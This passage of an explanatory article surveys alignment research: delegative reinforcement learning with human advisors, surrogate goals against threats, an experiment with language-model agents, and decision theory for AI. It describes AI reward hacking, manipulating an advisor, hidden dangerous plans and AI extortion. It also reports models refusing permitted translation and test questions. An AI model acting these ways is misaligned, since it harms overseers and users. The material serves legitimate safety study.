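A lower threshold η makes the agent less likely to discard the truth, but also makes it learn more slowly and delegate more. Longer intervals reduce the second loss and increase the last two. Kosoy balances them by making η proportional to the fourth root of 1 − γ and T proportional to the inverse of that root, so that all four losses shrink at the same rate. The designer therefore has to fix γ in advance.

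The number of hypotheses matters even more. Going from 10 to 100 multiplies the expression in the brackets by about two million, so the agent must look about two million times further ahead to get the same guarantee. Even in a small problem with 10 hypotheses, 5 actions, ε = 0.1, t = 9 and C = 1, the bound stays above 1 until the agent looks about 345 million rounds ahead. Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for shorter horizons. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but the theorem only shows that the agent learns eventually.

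The result on delegation is more encouraging because the number of times the agent asks for help grows only with the fourth root of its horizon. An agent that looks 10,000 times further ahead needs about ten times as much help.

### An environment where delegation fails

The theorem covers only environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. *Why Delegative RL Doesn't Work for Arbitrary Environments* gives a counterexample outside that class. The agent has three actions, a, b and c ("commit"), and gets no reward until it commits. If it commits after 1,000 rounds, it gets rewards over the next 1,000 and then none. The frequency of these rewards equals the share of a among its earlier choices in one version of the environment, and the share of b in the other.

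An advisor could know exactly when to commit but choose between a and b by coin flip until then. Each wrong flip loses only about one round of reward, so Kosoy counts this advisor as sane. But the advisor behaves identically in both versions, and so does the environment until the agent commits. By the time the agent can tell from the rewards which version it is in, it can no longer change its earlier choices. Its shares of the possible reward in the two versions add up to 1, so no agent can guarantee itself more than half in both.

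This rules out a general theorem for merely sane advisors, but Kosoy thought the method would still extend beyond finite environments to many with hidden or infinitely many states. She also considered requiring the advisor to avoid small losses that only appear much later, but feared this would be too demanding.

### Advisors who can't avoid every catastrophe

Kosoy admitted in 2017 that a human advisor can't really be expected to avoid every trap, and that this made DRL unsuitable for the use she cared about most, preventing catastrophes. For example, if someone else is about to release a dangerous AI, even the advisor's best action may end in disaster, so a theorem that assumes a safe advisor doesn't apply.

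*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* relaxes the assumption by allowing the advisor a small probability of losing long-term value. According to MIRI, the agent can then mitigate catastrophes that the advisor could not mitigate alone. This was probably the third winning post. The judges linked to three posts without giving titles, and MIRI names only the other two in its *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018).

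Kosoy also extended DRL to corrupt states, in which the agent can no longer trust its reward or its advisor. An AI is in such a state if it has hacked its own reward signal or manipulated its advisor into giving high rewards. Kosoy treats corruption as a trap. In each hypothesis, she replaces the corrupt states with a single inescapable state worth nothing, then runs the same algorithm. This protects the agent only if the advisor, while still reliable, never does anything that leads to corruption.

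### Objections

Commenting on the 2017 post, Michael Cohen noticed that one proof assumes the agent can reach every state from the starting state. He thought this limited the result to ergodic environments, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and so can never be trapped. The objection seems mistaken, because the assumption excludes only states the agent could never visit. It allows traps like the one in the two-action example, which the agent can reach from the start but can't leave. But Cohen was right to question Kosoy's remark that standard regret bounds apply only to episodes. In her 2019 paper, she wrote instead that most known bounds either use episodes or assume there are no traps.

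Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had written about DRL, doubted that traps were the main danger, because he thought an AI was unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident. He worried much more about an AI causing one deliberately. Kosoy answered that most deliberate catastrophes also involve ignorance. For example, an AI that hacks its reward doesn't know that its designers intended a different reward.

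Her other example was a malign hypothesis, one that predicts everything correctly until a false prediction could lead the agent to take a fatal action. At that point it conflicts with the other hypotheses about what is safe, so the agent delegates, and the advisor's choice is evidence against it. This works as long as the agent is still considering the true hypothesis. Shah thought finding the right set of hypotheses was the main difficulty. Kosoy replied that it was no harder than finding the right hypotheses for any generally intelligent AI, safe or not. Shah doubted this, because he expected far more hypotheses to lead to capable behaviour than to behaviour that is both capable and safe. Kosoy answered that any superintelligent AI would need sophisticated models of the world, including people, so modelling the advisor as well shouldn't be much harder.

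He also described an AI that builds a complicated gadget, which the advisor doesn't recognise as a self-replicating robot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy said that the advisor would never do something complicated without understanding it, so the AI couldn't either. To keep this from being too restrictive, the advisor would record their reasoning in a diary, and the AI would have to justify its plans there with explanations the advisor could have written. She conceded that this wasn't enough, since the AI could give every argument for a plan and none against it. She hoped to fix this with a form of debate.

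Another commenter objected that people may not act sanely in situations the AI has created. If the AI is halfway through building a nuclear reactor, an advisor who doesn't understand reactors may not know which actions are safe. This is the most serious problem for DRL as a practical proposal, because an AI is most useful for tasks its advisor can't do, where the advisor is least reliable.

Shah asked whether DRL was only a more efficient way of having a human review every action. Kosoy more or less agreed about the version she had then. She wanted a softer version that limits how far the AI's behaviour can depart from the advisor's, so that the AI acts like the advisor on their "best day". She planned to combine catastrophe mitigation with ideas from quantilization, the method Garrabrant had suggested for extremal Goodhart.

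### Kosoy's later work

Kosoy presented the 2019 paper at a workshop on safe machine learning. The paper gives the full algorithm but still covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. MIRI said she left out corruption and catastrophe mitigation for lack of space. MIRI called the models unrealistically simple, but saw them as a step towards learning systems that involve humans and have formal safety guarantees. Kosoy's research agenda, which won the third round, set out the wider programme.

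A later variant, timeline-based DRL, gives the human a larger role. In the discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a commenter worried about an unaligned AI that chooses human-like behaviour because it serves the AI's own purposes. The commenter also reported Kosoy's point that timeline-based DRL relies on the human to judge expected utility. The AI would then depend on a person's view of how good the outcomes are, as well as on which actions a person might take.

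### Mennen and Maxwell

Alex Mennen's *Learning Goals of Simple Agents* is about inferring an agent's goals, including those of an agent that plays a game. When Mowshowitz and colleagues announced the results, a commenter asked whether the idea came from a suggestion the commenter had made about a year and a half earlier, to use inferring the rules of checkers as a toy problem in learning values. Mennen didn't think so. He recalled having the idea at AI Summer Fellows 2017 and developing it a little later. He also recalled thinking first about learning which concepts an agent had been trained to recognise, and only then about learning the rules of the game it plays.

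John Maxwell's *Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration* describes a design for a safe AI, and won a prize for the philosophical ideas accompanying that design. An ontology is the set of concepts a system uses to describe the world, and the title suggests an AI that would generate its own.

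## How did the winners propose that agents handle threats, trust and prediction?

Baumann, Oesterheld and Mennen wrote about agents whose results depend on what other agents do. Baumann asked how an agent can limit the damage from threats. Oesterheld asked how an AI will choose when something has already predicted its choice. Mennen asked how an agent can make its conclusions trustworthy to another agent that reasons differently.

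### Surrogate goals

A threat does the most harm when the victim refuses and the threatener carries it out. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggested giving an agent a surrogate goal, an added goal of no importance in itself, so that threats target it instead of what the agent originally cared about. In his example, Alice wants to make money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob could threaten to kill her unless she pays. She changes her utility function so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, the sphere will exist but Alice will still be alive.

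This doesn't stop extortion. Alice may still pay, because she would now really hate the sphere. People can't easily change their goals this way, so Baumann thought the idea was more realistic for advanced AI systems. If an AI controls a lot of money and has learned what people want, another AI might try to extort it by threatening to kill people.

The surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with the agent's other goals. Platinum spheres of that exact size practically never occur, so Alice can ignore them unless somebody threatens her. She could also make the goal dormant, so that she minds a sphere only if someone creates it to carry out a threat. But then she needs a reliable way to recognise threats, which Baumann thought were quite difficult to distinguish from mutually beneficial trade.

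Bob also shouldn't be able to threaten both goals at once. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a death threat would threaten both. Even if the goals were unrelated, Bob might threaten her life as well as the sphere to make his threat stronger. Baumann proposes a surrogate goal with no upper limit. If Alice minds bigger spheres more, Bob can strengthen his threat by making the sphere bigger, without threatening her life.

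Credibility is harder, because Bob's choice depends on what he believes Alice cares about. If he thinks the sphere is a ruse, he will still threaten her life. Once Alice really hates spheres, she has a reason to hide it, so she should announce the change before she makes it. An AI could have the goal from the start, and a threatener might be able to check this by running a faithful simulation of the AI. In a follow-up, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann noticed that credibility conflicts with non-interference. Observers learn what an agent values largely from its behaviour. If it often takes trouble to avoid death but never tries to prevent spheres, they have little reason to think it cares about spheres.

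The last requirement is neutrality towards the threatener, which means the change should make threats neither more nor less attractive to Bob. He may punish Alice through her original goal if threats become less attractive, and she will face more extortion if they become more attractive. The balance can also shift over time, for example if better mining technology makes platinum cheap. Alice can't be sure which threat Bob will prefer, because he may know things about his own costs that she doesn't. She can make the sphere a clearly easier target, but Baumann pointed out that this weakens her bargaining position.

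Surrogate goals may not deflect threats when there are more than two agents. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat to create a sphere then affects only one of them, while a threat to Alice's life still affects the whole family, so Bob may prefer to threaten her life. To avoid this, the agents could all use the same mapping from original goals to surrogate goals, one that keeps similar goals similar. Baumann didn't know how they would agree on it, or how to stop some of them from gaining by choosing a different goal.

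Yudkowsky had already considered a similar patch and rejected it because the resulting utility function isn't reflectively consistent, meaning that the agent would want to change it again. Alice now hates platinum spheres, so she has the same reason to protect herself from threats about spheres as she once had to protect herself from threats to her life. She might add another surrogate goal or delete the one she has. Baumann answered that she could also come to value keeping her new utility function, though he admitted that it wasn't clear how to implement such a commitment. Forbidding changes could block ones she needs for other reasons. He thought the problem would disappear for an agent that follows updateless decision theory, which chooses the best overall policy instead of the best action at each moment. If the best policy is to treat threats about spheres as serious, the agent does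 so without modifying itself.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld had first suggested the idea to Baumann in conversation. In 2022, he and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised it to safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and it is safe if this holds however the agents would have played.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve and the worst outcome is for both to dare. The players could agree on a compromise in advance, but if each expects the other to swerve, neither will want one. The proposal is to replace the game with one that has the same incentives and better outcomes:

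| Player 1's choice | Player 2's choice | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Dare | Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve | Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Player 2 also has an option to concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never normally choose it, because swerving is always better. But the players can each write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, reveal their choices, and then follow a binding agreement. If player 1 wrote "dare" and player 2 wrote "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 transfers 3 of the 8 to player 2, leaving player 1 with 5 and player 2 with 3. If both wrote "dare", they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance that both really dare and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve.

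Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so neither player has a reason to play differently. If the agreement only made a double dare harmless, daring would be less risky and both players would do it more often. For the same reason, an agent with a surrogate goal has to mind the sphere as much as it minded the original threat.

Other researchers have extended the approach. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), the players are programs that renegotiate when their default choices would lead to an inefficient outcome. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games and found that letting players pay each other made safe improvements more common and larger. If the players can also sell an outside party a contract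 that depends on the result, an improvement exists in almost any game where one side's gain isn't exactly the other's loss.

A critic of surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements argued that agents won't keep treating conflict as seriously as before. If conflict does less harm, they have reasons to ignore threats they would previously have given in to, or to make threats they wouldn't have dared to make. The critic expected the method to achieve mostly what agents could already achieve by making contracts and being fairly transparent to each other.

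Oesterheld replied that he knew about this condition and didn't find it so unrealistic. He gave the example of two people who send lawyers to negotiate and pay them according to their results in the substitute game. The lawyers may know that their clients don't care about the surrogate threat, but they still earn most by negotiating as if it were real. He conceded that a client might hire a more aggressive lawyer because of the scheme. He also agreed that it would be a problem if he knew his AI would use surrogate goals in 20 years and trained it differently in the meantime. The critic accepted that the lawyer example might work, but suspected that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise.

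Both sides therefore accept that the scheme works only if people don't choose or train their agents differently because of it. That condition seems plausible for a single negotiation, but much less so for a company that keeps retraining its agents on their results, since the training would favour those that gave in less.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, 2026) tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to an ordinary threat. They built 101 scenarios, mostly with GPT-4, and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to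 burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** they explain surrogate goals to the model and tell it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** they train the model to answer surrogate threats as it answered ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** the model decides whether the text contains a surrogate threat, translates any such threat into the ordinary one, and responds to the translation. Each step has a separate context, so in the last step the model doesn't know that the original threat was harmless to the user.
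- **Three steps with trained translation:** this is the same procedure with a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

The researchers first had to get the models to behave sensibly without a surrogate goal. Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. They adjusted the prompts to fix both problems. For each scenario, they sampled 20 responses and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

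Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The comparison between the top two is rough because the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and on that model the three-step method produced responses for just 55 of the 101 scenarios. The model often refused to translate the threats, which caused the missing responses.

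The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat, the method changed the model's behaviour by at most about 1 to 5 percent. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 percent when the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 percent when it didn't. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 percent. The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, but it didn't hurt GPT-4's scores.

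Oesterheld and colleagues therefore favour the three-step method. They did the fine-tuning in April 2024, so the results are for models now several generations old. A bigger limitation is that the scenarios have no real threatener, so they test whether the target responds correctly to a surrogate threat, but not whether anybody would choose to make one. The researchers had their agents care equally about both kinds of threat, which gives a threatener no reason to prefer the harmless one. They suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats, though this could change how it behaves towards threateners who ignore the surrogate goal. They also suggest that future tests measure how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

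### Newcomb's problem and futarchy

When Oesterheld entered his winning work, he said it was about the "implementation problem of decision theory". He asked which decision theory a given AI design would follow, rather than which theory is right, a question philosophers disagree about.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. Suppose a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or just the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99 percent of the time has already guessed your choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone.

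Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news. Taking one box is good evidence that the million is there, so its value under EDT is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, and would even if the predictor were right only 50.1 percent of the time. Under causal decision theory (CDT), only the action's effects count. The contents of the box are already fixed, and whatever they are, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, so CDT recommends taking both.

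Oesterheld (2019) noted in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that similar situations are easy to create for software, even without such a predictor. An AI that interacts with a copy of itself faces one, because its choice is evidence of what the copy will do.

In a futarchy, a form of government invented by the economist Robin Hanson, people bet on how well things will go with and without a proposed policy, and the government chooses the option with the better forecast. Oesterheld pointed out in 2017 that this amounts to evidential decision theory (EDT). In Newcomb's problem, traders would bet on the winnings from taking one box in one market and from taking both in another. Bets on the rejected option are void, so traders need to estimate the winnings from an option given that it is chosen. The prices should be about $990,000 for one box and $11,000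 for both, so the futarchy takes one box. A causal decision theorist who thought the million had a 50% chance of being there might value the options at $500,000 and $501,000, but a trader who paid close to $501,000 for the second would lose heavily if it were chosen.

Writers disagree about whether this is a fault. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, which credits Oesterheld with the point, gives the example of a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square. The statue would make the country slightly poorer, but traders may think a market would approve something so wasteful only when the economy was strong. They then expect more prosperity if the bull goes ahead, so the market approves it. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson attributes this kind of bias to information that comes out after traders set the prices but before the decision. He has argued that this bias is rare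 if the market itself decides.

Another proposed remedy is to make some decisions by coin flip, so that approval is weaker evidence about the economy. But deciding 5 percent of cases this way barely helps. If the market approves the bull in 90 percent of good times, the coin flips lower this only to 88 percent. The bull example shows that following EDT can lead to worse outcomes, but in Newcomb's problem, following the same pricing rule nearly always wins the million.

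### Approval-directed agents

Oesterheld applied the question to an agent that tries to get the highest possible score from an overseer. Christiano had proposed such agents in 2014, and Oesterheld used them as a model of reinforcement learning. He assumed that the overseer's score is an estimate of how good the outcome will be. The agent may use one decision theory to choose an action while the overseer uses another to score it. What the overseer can see determines which theory governs the result.

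If the overseer sees how much money the agent won, the score reflects the money. A CDT agent reasons that its choice can't change what is in the boxes and takes both, while an EDT agent takes one, whichever theory the overseer prefers. But if the overseer sees only the choice, it has to estimate the winnings from that. With a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time, an EDT overseer scores taking one box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000. The choice causes the score, so even a CDT agent takes one box. A CDT overseer always scores taking both boxes $1,000 higher, so even an EDT agent takes both.

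| Agent | Overseer | If the overseer sees the money | If the overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | EDT | Two boxes | One box |
| EDT | CDT | One box | Two boxes |

Designers who want the overseer's decision theory to govern the agent's choices should therefore have the overseer score each action before seeing the outcome. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. For cases where the overseer sees the action and some of the outcome, Oesterheld advised giving both the overseer and the agent the right decision theory. His proofs cover only single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and he left open which decision theory existing learning algorithms follow.

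Oesterheld gave a partial answer in a short note, *Doing what has worked well in the past* (2018), which shows that an agent that repeats whatever has worked best for it so far ends up following EDT. For example, an agent that has faced the 99 percent predictor many times will have averaged about $990,000 when it took one box and $11,000 when it took both.

The prize seems to have helped this research continue. Someone who was evidently Oesterheld commented on the results that Mowshowitz and colleagues posted, entering a post on learning and Newcomb's problem for the second round. The commenter said that James Bell had made an important point in a comment on that post. In 2021, Bell, Oesterheld and two others published *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They studied the theory of algorithms that learn the value of each action, in problems that reinforcement learning researchers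 had largely ignored. Researchers still use Newcomb's problem to test agent designs. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), both CDT and EDT misrepresent the problem's causal structure.

### Trusting a stronger reasoner

Mennen's post on legibility begins with two agents that reason in different formal theories. The stronger agent can prove that the weaker agent's theory is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. The weaker agent can't prove the same about the stronger agent's theory, so it has no guarantee that the stronger agent's conclusions are true. Mennen proposes that when the stronger agent wants the weaker one to rely on its conclusions, it should reason only in a third theory that the weaker agent can prove sound. The weaker agent also has to know that the stronger one has done this, so the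 stronger agent should decide quickly enough for the weaker one to simulate the decision.

He applied this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Normally, the predictor simulates the agent, and the agent takes one box because it knows the prediction will be right. A predictor with less computing power can still predict the agent, since the agent doesn't have to use all of its own power. But the agent may not trust the predictor's reasoning.

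A predictor that wants the agent to take one box can commit to a weak theory that the agent knows is sound, and then simulate the agent. A weak theory is enough because the predictor only has to conclude that a program will do the same thing the next time it runs. The agent simulates the predictor up to the point of the commitment, concludes that the prediction will be correct, and takes one box. The agent doesn't need to simulate the rest, so the two don't simulate each other forever.

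Mennen's other application is an AI that designs its own successors. It tries to prove that each successor reasons soundly, but it can't prove that its own theory is sound, so each successor has to use a weaker one. Mennen arranges the theories in levels. Level 0 is ordinary arithmetic, and each higher level adds the assumption that all the levels below it are sound. An agent at level 10 can trust a successor at level 9 or lower.

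Mennen numbers the levels with ordinals, which continue past all the finite numbers, because ordinary numbers would soon run out. The first infinite ordinal is ω. An agent at level ω can give its successor any finite level, such as a billion, and doesn't have to choose which until it builds the successor. An agent that starts from a higher ordinal can even put off deciding when to set a limit. Every chain of successors must end, but it can be astronomically long, so Mennen didn't consider this a serious obstacle.

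The agent can also leave notes for its successors. It labels each note with the level at which it checked the contents, and a successor can trust the note if the successor's level is higher than the label. For example, a successor at level 5 can rely on a note labeled 3, but one at level 3 can't. The agent can label facts that don't involve reasoning about agents 0, so they remain usable until the last step.

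One commenter said this was exactly what they had wanted for the problem of the weak predictor, but asked how an agent would know when to use it, and whether it could easily tell that an agent with a more limited reasoning system was out there. The question doesn't arise in Mennen's examples, because the predictor already knows which agent it faces and an AI knows that it will have successors. An agent dealing with strangers would have to find out which agents need to trust it, and which theories those agents can prove sound, before it could choose a theory to limit itself to.
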